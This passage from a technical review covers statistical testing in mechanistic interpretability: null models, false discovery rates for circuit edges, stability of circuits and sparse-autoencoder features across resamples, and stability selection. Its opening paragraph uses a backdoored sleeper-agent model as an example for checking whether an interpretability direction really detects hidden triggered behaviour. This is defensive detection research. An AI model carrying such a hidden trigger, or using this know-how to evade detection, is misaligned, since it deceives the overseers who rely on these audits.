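Testing a more specific claim requires a null model that differs from the real network only in the mechanism being tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests reinitialising a single block of layers or using a partly trained checkpoint. For the sleeper agent, a natural null model would be the same model fine-tuned on the same data without the trigger. If a direction separates the two kinds of prompt equally well in that model, it isn't detecting the hidden behaviour.

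These closer comparisons take more compute than random networks, which need no training. Testing 100 random networks is feasible even for fairly large models. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 fine-tuned copies, which is feasible for a small model but takes a lot of compute for a frontier one. A developer with a single comparison model can't get a p-value below 0.5 from this test and has to argue from the size of the difference instead.

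## Error rates for circuits and their edges

Flagging a circuit involves more claims than the single one involved in flagging a latent, because each edge is supposed to matter and the edges together are supposed to carry out the behaviour. A circuit can include an edge the behaviour doesn't need or omit one it does, and the whole circuit can perform no better than a random subgraph of the same size.

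If a researcher flags 68 edges with an FDR of 10%, about seven of them are unneeded on average, but the FDR doesn't measure how many needed edges are missing. Missing edges do more harm in a circuit than in a list of latents, because information has to travel along an unbroken path. If a path has five edges and each test has 80% power, independent tests find the whole path only 33% of the time. Unneeded edges are easy to overlook because they often don't change a circuit's performance.

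*AtP* (2024) describes a check for components that a circuit search has missed. A fast approximate method first picks out the components with large effects, and the researcher then patches random subsets of the rest. If these patches barely change the output, the researcher can put a statistical bound on the size of any effect the fast method missed.

### Five tests for a circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) is still the most systematic attempt to test published circuits. Let $s(M)$ be the score of the model $M$ on a random prompt, for example the log-odds of the right answer over a wrong one. Let $s(C)$ be the score when only the circuit $C$ works normally, and $s(\bar{C})$ the score when everything except the circuit works normally. In most of the experiments, the disabled edges carry values from a similar prompt that lacks the key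 information.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit performs as well as the model. Its null hypothesis is that each outscores the other about equally often:

$$\Big|P\big(s(C) > s(M)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big| < 0.1.$$

The test statistic is the distance between one half and the share of prompts on which the circuit scores higher.

The independence test compares the full model's scores with those of the part that remains after the circuit is removed. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the two sets of scores should be unrelated, so the null hypothesis is $s(\bar{C}) \perp s(M)$. The test statistic is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which also detects nonlinear relations, and the p-value comes from shuffling one of the two lists of scores.

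The minimality test looks for redundant edges. The importance of edge $e$ is the average absolute change in score when it is removed from the circuit:

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|s(C) - s(C_{-e})\big|.$$

To find out how large this number is for a useless edge, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and measure the change. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times. The null hypothesis is that edge $e$ matters more than over 90% of these reference edges, and rejecting it means the edge is redundant. They apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested.

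The other two tests compare the circuit with random circuits $C^r$, which Shi and colleagues build from random paths between input and output. Let $F(A)$ be the average squared difference between the model's score and the score of a subgraph $A$, so that lower values mean a closer match. The null hypotheses for sufficiency and partial necessity are

$$P\big(F(C) < F(C^r)\big) < 0.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\big(F(\bar{C}) > F(\bar{C^r})\big) \leq 0.9.$$

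Rejecting the first null hypothesis means the circuit matches the model better than at least 90% of random circuits. Rejecting the second means removing the circuit does more damage than removing at least 90% of random circuits. Both tests are binomial tests on 100 random circuits, so at the 5% level at least 96 of the 100 comparisons must favor the circuit.

### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two have a known structure because a compiler built their transformers from short programs. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits are from GPT-2 Small, and the induction and docstring circuits are from toy transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit predicts variable names in Python documentation.

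| Circuit | Share of prompts on which it outscores the model | p-value for independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | always ties | 1.000 | pass |
| Induction | 3% | 0.669 | pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | 0.01 | fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | 0.000 | fail |
| Docstring | 10% | 0.01 | pass in the main text, fail in the appendix |

All four circuits from trained models failed the equivalence test, and only the induction circuit passed the independence test. (Ticks in the paper's own table of these results mean that a circuit passed. The caption says that they mean a rejected null hypothesis, which contradicts the text for all three tests.)

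The equivalence test was not run on the compiled circuits. These circuits always tie with the model, so their probability of outscoring it is zero, and a perfect copy would violate the null hypothesis as written. Counting a tie as half a win would fix this.

Shi and colleagues then removed edges one at a time, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, without making the circuit less faithful to the model. A different order of removal might have kept different edges, so these shares are not strict estimates of the false discovery proportion. But they weaken the common practice of validating edges by comparing them with a circuit found by hand. ACDC's 68 greater-than edges seemed trustworthy because they all belonged to the hand-made circuit, but membership is poor evidence that an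 edge is needed if about half of that circuit's edges can be removed. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, still uses recovery of published components as one of its three validity checks.

The circuits did better in comparisons with random circuits. The induction and docstring circuits matched their models more closely than random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the two GPT-2 circuits matched theirs more closely than random circuits with 90%. Removing any of the four damaged the model significantly more than removing random edges from outside the circuit, but this no longer held for the docstring circuit when the random edges could come from anywhere in the model.

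When disabled edges carried values from a similar prompt, disabling the entire model changed the score less than disabling the circuit alone for both GPT-2 circuits. This didn't happen when the edges carried zeros. Shi and colleagues therefore conclude that the damage from disabling a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

### Tests that a circuit can pass by default

A significance level protects a claim about a circuit only if the claim follows from rejecting the null hypothesis.

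| Test | The circuit passes if the null hypothesis is | Mistake that the 5% level limits |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | not rejected | Calling an equivalent circuit different |
| Independence | not rejected | Finding leftover information where there is none |
| Minimality | not rejected for any edge | Calling a needed edge redundant |
| Sufficiency | rejected | Calling an ordinary circuit unusually faithful |
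| Partial necessity | rejected | Calling ordinary damage unusually large |

The first three tests are easier for a circuit to pass when the experiment is careless, for example when it uses too little data. A circuit that outscores the model on 24% of prompts, as the indirect-object circuit does, would pass the equivalence test about 4% of the time with 100 prompts but 73% of the time with ten. The induction circuit's success in the independence test has the same weakness, because it rests on only 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these two tests miss a real difference.

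The remedy is to make the null hypothesis that the circuit is inadequate, so that more data help only good circuits pass. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* does this for a circuit's recovery, the share of the original score that returns when the researcher copies the circuit's normal activations into a run on a corrupted prompt. A 13-head circuit for the indirect-object task had an average recovery of 0.972, and 102 prompts were enough to certify a recovery of at least 0.90. But a three-head circuit had a recovery of 0.964 and needed only 110 prompts, so the certificate is not evidence that the other ten heads belong in the circuit.

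In the minimality test, Bonferroni's correction limits false reports that an edge is redundant, not false inclusions. It becomes stricter as the circuit grows, which makes it easier for each edge to stay. With 50 circuit edges and 1,000 reference edges, an edge stays if it matters more than about 87% of the reference edges, even though the standard is 90%. Reversing the null hypothesis would limit false inclusions instead, and an edge would then have to matter more than about 93% of the reference edges to stay.

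Even so, 90% is a low standard for a large search. A useless edge that behaves like the reference edges has a 10% chance of beating 90% of them. GPT-2 Small has roughly 32,000 edges in ACDC's version of the graph, so if nearly all were useless, about 3,200 would qualify. The standard has to rise with the number of candidates. BH would raise it, using p-values computed from each edge's rank among the reference edges. With 10,000 reference edges, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001, and BH at a level of 0.05 could flag edges only if at least 64 of them reached it.

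### What random circuits can establish

Researchers now commonly use random circuits as a baseline. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes null baselines in its checklist for claims about minimal circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the damage from ablating its top-ranked edges with that from ablating random groups of the same size.

A circuit's p-value depends on the null hypothesis. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) identified a circuit of six of the 16 attention heads in a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. With only these heads active, the network reached an AUC of 0.953. Of 200 random sets of six heads, eight did at least as well. The Monte Carlo p-value for the hypothesis that the circuit is just another random set is $(1+8)/201 \approx 0.045$. The sufficiency test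 of Shi and colleagues would give 0.0014 for the same data, because its null hypothesis is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random sets.

The second p-value measures only how certain we are of the circuit's rank. If the circuit kept outperforming 96% of random sets, drawing 2,000 sets instead of 200 would make the second p-value far smaller but leave the first near 0.04. There are 8,008 possible sets of six heads, so 4% means about 320 of them perform as well as the circuit.

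Neither p-value accounts for the search that produced the circuit. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 subgraphs on some prompts and keeps the best. Even if the subgraphs' scores differ only by chance, the winner will beat about 99.9% of random subgraphs on those prompts. Testing on fresh prompts removes this advantage. But in almost any network, some subgraphs really are better than others, and a search will find them whether or not the network has a compact mechanism for the task. To account for this, the researcher has to repeat the whole search on null models.

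The kind of random circuit also matters. Edges drawn uniformly, such as 68 from 32,000, will rarely connect the input to the output, so beating them is weak evidence for a circuit. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by using random paths. A competing circuit is harder to beat. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a model further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, then intervenes on the resulting circuit to flip the model's answer. This worked as predicted in 93% of cases, against 3% for a random set of the same size. A matched circuit from the frozen model reached 73.5%, which reduces the advantage from 90 percentage points to 19.5.

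### A false discovery rate for edges

The tests so far either judge the circuit as a whole or look for edges to remove. To bound the share of wrong edges, a researcher could treat every edge in the graph as a candidate and run a screen, as for latents.

For each edge $e$ and prompt $i$, patch that edge alone and let $D_{ei}$ be the drop in the score. Let $\bar{D}_e$ be the average drop over $n$ prompts and $s_e$ the standard deviation. The obvious null hypothesis is that the true average is zero, with the test statistic

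$$t_e = \frac{\bar{D}_e}{s_e/\sqrt{n}}.$$

This null hypothesis is too easy to reject to be useful for circuits. Suppose there are 100 prompts and the standard deviation is half the average drop. Then $t_e = 10/0.5 = 20$, and the edge passes any correction, whether the average drop is 0.5 or 0.0005. Such a small spread is plausible because circuit studies often generate all their prompts from one template, so an edge tends to have a similar effect on each. The problem is worse if the researcher averages absolute changes, as in the minimality test, because the average is then above zero if the edge affects even one prompt.

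As with latents, the null hypothesis therefore needs a minimum effect $d_{\min}$. For edges that support the behaviour it is that the true average drop is at most $d_{\min}$, and the test statistic becomes

$$t_e = \frac{\bar{D}_e - d_{\min}}{s_e/\sqrt{n}}.$$

Edges that work against the behaviour need a second test in the other direction. The p-values then go into BH. To flag 68 of 32,000 edges at a level of 0.05, BH requires p-values of at most about 0.0001, or a test statistic of at least about 3.7. With 100 prompts and a standard deviation equal to half the average drop, an edge passes if its average drop is at least 1.23 times the minimum.

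All the edges share the same prompts, and many share a component, so e-BH is the safer choice. Each of the 68 edges would then need an e-value of about 9,400.

The researcher also has to decide how to add up effects within a prompt, because an edge usually stands for a connection at every token position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that positive and negative effects at different positions can cancel. Adding absolute values prevents this but favours edges with many tiny effects over edges with one large effect. The two methods define different null hypotheses, so the researcher should choose one before looking at the results.

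Exact patching takes one forward pass per edge (*Beyond Patching*, 2026), so testing 32,000 edges on 100 prompts takes 3.2 million passes. This is feasible for a small model, but interpreting the average drop is harder.

### An edge has no single effect

Edges can back each other up, as latents A and B did in the French example. Suppose a later layer needs only one of edges 1 and 2. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 for an intact edge and 0 for a patched one, and let the score be

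$$x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2.$$

Patching either edge alone leaves the score at 1, but patching both lowers it to 0. The edge-by-edge screen therefore flags neither edge, while ACDC removes whichever edge it visits first and keeps the other. Both results are correct, because the screen tests each edge's effect in the full model and ACDC tests its effect given the edges already removed.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give the general form of this interaction. If patching changes two activations by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the effect of patching both differs from the sum of the separate effects by approximately

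$$\delta_1^\top H_{12}\,\delta_2,$$

where $H_{12}$ contains the second derivatives of the score with respect to the two activations. In the example, the two separate effects are zero and this term is $-1$, which accounts for the whole drop. Measuring it for all pairs of 32,000 edges would take about 512 million calculations, and larger groups can interact too.

Such interactions are common in real circuits. In *Circuit Condensation*, an edge interacted with a median of 7.4 others. GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit has backup heads that mostly take over once the main heads are ablated, so scores from the intact model can understate the backup heads' importance. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) warns for a similar reason that scoring each edge separately and then assembling a circuit may be less accurate than a sequential search like ACDC's, even with exact patching.

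Interactions also complicate the idea of a minimal circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four versions. In a locally minimal circuit, removing any one component breaks the circuit. The strongest version, cardinal minimality, requires that no smaller circuit would work. Shi and colleagues test only single edges, so their test can't rule out a smaller circuit. *Circuit Condensation* settled whether a smaller circuit would work for 19 circuits of at most 13 edges by testing every subset of each. Testing every subset is infeasible for a circuit of 68 edges, which has about $3 \times 10^{20}$ of them.

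### Greedy search and fresh prompts

ACDC makes thousands of decisions on one set of prompts, and each edge it deletes changes the network in which it measures the next edge's effect. P-values computed on those prompts would overstate the evidence for the edges it keeps, just as they do for a latent chosen and tested on the same texts.

Splitting the prompts solves much of this. The researcher runs the search on one set, fixes the resulting circuit, and tests its edges on fresh prompts. Each edge then has a well-defined null hypothesis, which is that removing it from this circuit lowers the score by at most $d_{\min}$ on average. With 68 edges and 1,000 prompts, the tests take 68,000 patched runs plus 1,000 runs of the intact circuit. If the p-values are valid and their dependence is of a kind BH allows, BH bounds the expected share of confirmed edges whose true average effect is at most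 $d_{\min}$.

The researcher should not remove all the unconfirmed edges at once. If the circuit contains both edges from the example, neither is confirmed, but removing both would destroy the behaviour. The researcher can instead remove edges one at a time using the original prompts, then test the smaller circuit on another fresh set of prompts.

A bound on wrong edges doesn't cover missing ones, so they need a separate test. The simplest is a one-sided test of the circuit's recovery, also on fresh prompts. High recovery doesn't show that every relevant edge is present, but it limits how much the missing edges can matter in total. The test has to keep only the selected edges intact. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component that the circuit uses. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy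 by up to 85 percentage points.

### Gradients estimate a different average

Researchers often replace exact patching with attribution patching, which needs only a few passes for all the edges together. If $S(a)$ is the score as a function of an activation $a$, and patching changes $a$ by $\delta$, the exact effect and its approximation are

$$\Delta = S(a+\delta) - S(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla S(a) \cdot \delta.$$

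A screen based on $\hat{\Delta}$ tests whether the average of $\hat{\Delta}$ exceeds the minimum, so its null hypothesis differs from that of a test on the exact effect. For example, if $S(a) = a^2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 0 to 1, the exact effect is 1 but the approximation is 0. Adding prompts would make the wrong estimate more precise, and correcting for multiple tests would not fix it. *AtP* identifies two causes of such misses in real transformers. Attention can be so concentrated that its gradient nearly vanishes, and positive and negative effects can cancel.

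Zhang and Wang show that the leading error is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score and depends on the whole network after the patched component. In three families of models, this curvature was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so local corrections don't work. Computing the error term takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary backward pass. Dividing its size by $|\hat{\Delta}|$ gives a reliability score, and a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

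This suggests using gradients only to choose candidates. The researcher shortlists edges with attribution patching, corrects the unreliable estimates, and then tests the remaining edges with exact patches on fresh prompts. The final p-values then apply to the exact effect. Edges that the gradients missed are never tested, so the shortlist reduces power but doesn't invalidate the error bound.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used gradient scores in a procedure close to an edge-by-edge test. They resampled the prompts ten times with replacement, calculated each edge's score in every resample, and kept an edge only if a confidence interval for its score excluded a threshold value. They wanted to remove edges whose scores changed sign between samples. On the validation data, this filter improved one of the benchmark's two measures of circuit quality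 in all six combinations of model and task.

However, the intervals are too narrow to bound errors. The standard deviation across resamples already estimates the standard error of an edge's score, but Nikankin and colleagues also divide it by $\sqrt{10}$. With a threshold of zero, an edge whose true average score is zero would pass about 55% of the time instead of 5%. Adding resamples would shrink the intervals further without adding data. The method also doesn't correct for the number of edges.

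### Frameworks that exist so far

*High-Dimensional Statistics*, a May 2026 review of the field's open problems by Maleki, Sen and colleagues, observed that many interpretability findings depend on small sets of examples or qualitative judgements. It called on statisticians to develop multiple-testing frameworks for validating circuits when researchers screen thousands of neurons. Two months later, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* offered Bonferroni's correction for scans over many components and named false discovery rate (FDR) control with e-values as the immediate next step.

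Some circuit studies already use BH, but not to control the FDR among a circuit's edges. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compared clusters of neurons with random groups and applied BH across networks. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applied it to 18 combinations of model and intervention.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, does apply BH to edges, though without running the model on a task. Each edge joins a component that writes to the residual stream to a later one that reads from it. If $W$ is the matrix with which the first writes and $R$ the matrix with which the second reads, their coupling is

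$$\frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The coupling is high when the second component reads from the directions to which the first writes. For random orientations in $d$ dimensions, the squared coupling averages exactly $1/d$. But 47% of the pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 Small were at least two standard deviations above this level, so testing against random orientation would have flagged nearly half of all candidates.

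Wang therefore used an empirical null distribution, estimated from the median and a robust measure of spread for each type of connection and distance between layers. Applying BH at a level of 0.05 to flag pairs with unusually high couplings selected 1,051 of 28,512 candidate edges between heads (3.7%). The claimed FDR of at most 5% depends on the couplings of unexceptional pairs being normally distributed. If the couplings in each group instead followed an exponential distribution, with no exceptional pairs, the same procedure would flag about 7% of them, more than Wang selected. The real distribution may be much closer to normal.

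The map is still informative. Wang divided the graph into communities, and one community of 30 heads contained all five known induction heads. Ablating this community removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier in a text, against a median of 1.9% for five random groups matched by layer. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%. Most of the other 25 had little effect individually, so testing heads one at a time would have missed their joint contribution.

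*The Tangled Web They Weave* comes closest to a complete framework because it combines interventions, a minimum effect for each link and a correction across links. But it tests a group's effect on a target only if the smaller groups within it have already passed, so it can miss neurons that can substitute for each other and have no separate effect. The number of candidates also grows quickly. The 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small would give up to about 3.7 million ordered combinations of two components acting on a third. The published experiments use networks with at most eight internal neurons.

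No published method yet seems to control the FDR over the edges of a task circuit in a language model. Khera's combination of paired ablations and e-BH could be adapted to test edges instead of latents, provided that the researcher first fixes the surrounding circuit and then runs the tests on prompts not used in the search.

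## Features and circuits that change when the analysis is repeated

A circuit search often returns a different circuit when a researcher repeats it on new prompts. One possible cause is instability, which means that the result varies with the finite sample of prompts used, a problem that more data would reduce. Another possible cause is non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible circuits fit equally well, even with unlimited data.

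*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the difference precise. Let $e$ be a candidate explanation, and let $q$ be a question that it should answer, such as how the output changes when a researcher patches a certain edge. Let $D$ measure how far the explanation's answer is from the network's. The risk of $e$ is its average error over all such questions:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer of } e \text{ to } q)\big].$$

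The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest risk $L$. Instability comes from error in estimating $L$, whereas non-identifiability means that two or more explanations share the lowest true value of $L$. In the earlier example, a later layer needs only one of edges 1 and 2, so a circuit with edge 1 and a circuit with edge 2 tie because they reproduce the behaviour equally well on every prompt.

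### What this does to the notion of a false discovery

Instability leaves the notion intact. Each null hypothesis is still true or false, and the FDR, as an average over repetitions, already allows for lists that vary. But the overlap between two lists is a poor guide to how many of their flags are false. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries in either list:

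$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose 200 latents are related to sentiment, and a screen flags each with 50% probability and never flags an unrelated one. Two screens on independent samples would then share about 50 of 150 distinct flags, an overlap of 0.33, even though every flag is correct. Conversely, latent C, which fires on accented letters, would appear in every repetition of a search for the French latent and would still be mislabeled as "French".

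Non-identifiability is a more serious problem, because "edge 1 belongs to the circuit" is neither true nor false until the researcher specifies which circuit. The claim could mean that every adequate circuit contains edge 1, which is false, or that at least one does, which is true. A researcher can test either version, but a p-value for one is not evidence for the other.

### One hundred resamples

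In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (ICML 2026), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard reported how much circuits change when only the data change. They used attribution patching and its refinements to search for circuits in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were indirect object identification, greater-than comparison and subject-verb agreement. For each task, they drew 100 bootstrap resamples (sampled from the original prompts with replacement) and reran the whole search on each. They also tried new datasets and paraphrased prompts.

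| What changed between runs | Mean overlap between circuits | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. An overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. A search could produce this overlap by always selecting the same 44 edges and selecting each of another 112 borderline edges half the time. Méloux and colleagues also suspect that there may be a stable core, which their measure would not detect because it counts all edges equally.

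The order of the rows is hard to explain. When a search ranks edges by their average scores, two bootstrap resamples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size, so something other than sampling error, perhaps the size of the datasets, probably contributes to the gap. The rows also don't average over the same tasks, because subject-verb agreement had no paraphrases.

The study attributed some of the variation to differences in each edge's effect from prompt to prompt. When it measured these effects in GPT-2 Small with exact patching, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. That is manageable, since averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to about 5% of the mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, and the same precision then takes more than four times as many prompts.

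Changing the method's settings had far larger effects. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two variants of one method returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges with only three in common, an overlap of 0.086. Both circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of inputs. For the indirect-object task, circuits of nine and six edges shared one edge (0.071), but both gave a different answer from the model on 69% of inputs. Comparing two circuits that fail to reproduce a behaviour provides little evidence about whether it has a unique mechanism. Different settings also estimate different quantities, such as a median effect instead of a total, so collecting more prompts may not make the circuits more similar.

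Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Low overlap is a useful warning, but overlap doesn't measure error. Two circuits that each contain a random 90% of a network's edges overlap by 0.82, and a search that makes the same mistake every time scores 1. Méloux and colleagues also stress that their results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, because some of the variation could come from finite samples or the approximations.

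### Every explanation of a tiny network

A researcher can rule out sampling error by testing every possible input. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this with very small networks trained on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR has only four possible input combinations, and a network with two hidden layers of three neurons is small enough for researchers to list every subgraph.

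They first listed every circuit in the network that matched the full network on every input, then every way to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations. They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry its intermediate values. XOR, for example, can be computed as "at least one input, but not both" or as "only the left input or only the right one". To test a match, they copied the chosen neurons' activations from one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted.

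No stage of the analysis produced a unique explanation. Many circuits matched the network perfectly, single circuits had several valid interpretations, more than one algorithm passed every intervention test, and one algorithm could match several different sets of neurons. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits remain even after selecting for both faithfulness and small size.

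These networks are tiny, but a counting argument suggests that ties between circuits are more likely in larger ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with network size that some must produce nearly the same output, and small differences don't matter if the model's answer outscores the alternatives by a clear margin. For example, if 30 edges each add between 0 and 1 to a score, their roughly one billion subsets all have totals between 0 and 30. If we divide that range into steps of 0.001, the average step contains about 36,000 subsets. Matching on more prompts is harder, because three prompts give 27 trillion combinations of steps, far more than there are subsets, so this argument no longer guarantees a tie.

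*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons in trained language models from three families and tested every subset of each group on questions that require combining two facts. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether different circuits do different things. In their main task, copying, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some other tokens and then A B C again, and should predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixture. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with fresh tokens each time, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

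In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had a mean overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for two from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable in all five models. The circuits' behaviour suggests that the models process rare and common words similarly, since a circuit was on average only two or three percentage points less accurate on other bands than on its own. Comparing only the circuits' structures could suggest the opposite. When a circuit was tested on another draw from the same band, its accuracy was between 99% and 102% of the original, although in the largest model only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three draws.

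Another test started from the core of edges common to all five conditions and added edges found for one band. The added edges raised accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the band they were found for. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the test may have added every edge outside the core, including many that other bands' circuits also contain. The paper describes the added edges as unique to one band, but in every model the reported gain equals the whole accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit.

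The comparison could have missed small differences, because it had 80% power only for advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It showed a same-band advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. That advantage disappeared when Bayat Makou and colleagues set the missing edges to zero instead of giving them values from another prompt, but this also reduced the three largest models to near chance, leaving little room for any difference. The circuits were also not interchangeable in every pairing. In the largest model, circuits for rarer tokens reached 92.1% on more common tokens, while circuits for more common tokens reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer tokens being larger.

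They also checked that their method can detect separate mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing. Seven learned both rules. In six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. The search then found circuits that overlapped by 0.789 within a rule and 0.211 between rules. Circuits were 99.9% accurate on their own rule and 57.7% accurate on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. This is convincing evidence that the method can detect mechanisms that are almost entirely separate, but it doesn't show that the method would distinguish mechanisms that share most of their parts.

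Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that instability and non-uniqueness both contribute. They leave open whether the models contain several independent routes, because establishing that would require targeted ablations of several circuits. Removing a single circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases, but it also removed the edges that most circuits share.

### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

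SAE latents also change when training is repeated. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

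Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They pair the latents of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairs that maximise the total similarity of their decoder directions, and then average the absolute cosines. The average was about 0.80 for SAEs that keep the $k$ largest values on each token and were trained on Pythia-160M, whereas unrelated directions would score below about 0.15. Agreement was higher for latents that fire more often, rising from 0.514 for the rarest to 0.964 for the most frequent.

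The two studies also differ on which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found these top-$k$ SAEs more dependent on the seed than SAEs with a sparsity penalty, while Song and colleagues found them the most consistent of seven types. The studies used different measures, and an average cosine can be high even if many pairs fall short of a strict standard for a match. Song and colleagues also used a much smaller dictionary. For each type, they chose the settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable value than to a typical one.

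When there are more latents than concepts, several latents can represent one concept about equally well, and different runs can learn different ones. In a simulation with 80 true concepts and 160 latents, Song and colleagues found that the latents matched the concepts with an average cosine of 0.95, but latents from two runs matched each other with only 0.77. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) describes another way for equally good solutions to differ. If a concept occupies a plane, one SAE may describe it with two perpendicular directions and another with the same two directions turned by 45 degrees. The best cosine between the two SAEs' latents is then only 0.71, although both have found the same plane. In the paper's experiments on language models, the unstable latents had little individual effect on reconstruction or prediction and mostly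 responded to rare surface patterns.

In a screen, the list of null hypotheses therefore changes with the seed. A latent that no other seed reproduces can still be related to sentiment, and flagging it is then correct. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the model itself has a separate unit for whatever the latent detects, whereas a claim about the plane would still hold under a different seed.

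### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned repetition into an error bound. Applied to circuits, their method draws a random half of the prompts, runs the search and records the selected edges. After many such draws, the researcher keeps the edges that the search selected in at least a share $\pi$ of them. Let $p$ be the number of candidate edges, $q$ the average number selected per draw and $V$ the number of null edges that the researcher keeps. Under certain assumptions,

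$$\mathbb{E}[V] \leq \frac{1}{2\pi - 1} \cdot \frac{q^2}{p}.$$

With 10,000 edges, 100 selected per draw and a threshold of 90%, the bound is $100^2/(0.8 \times 10{,}000) = 1.25$ false edges.

The square comes from comparing two halves of the data. Suppose the search is equally likely to select any null edge and does no worse than random guessing. Its probability of selecting a given null edge from one half is then at most $q/p = 0.01$. The other half contains different prompts, so the probability of selecting the edge from both is at most 0.0001. An edge that the search selects in 90% of all halves must be selected in both halves of at least 80% of the splits. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most $0.0001/0.8 = 0.000125$ for each null edge, so the expected number of such edges among 10,000 null edges is at most 1.25.

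| Edges selected per draw | Threshold 60% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 20 | 8 | 5 |

The bound limits the expected number of false discoveries, not the FDR. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) points out that this number can exceed one. The bound also limits the FWER, but keeping the FWER at 5% with a 90% threshold requires a search that selects only 20 edges per draw.

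Meinshausen and Bühlmann took data on the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of bacteria and scrambled the data for all but six genes. A sparse regression tuned for prediction selected 14 scrambled genes, but ranking genes by how often the regression selected them put four of the six intact genes ahead of every scrambled one.

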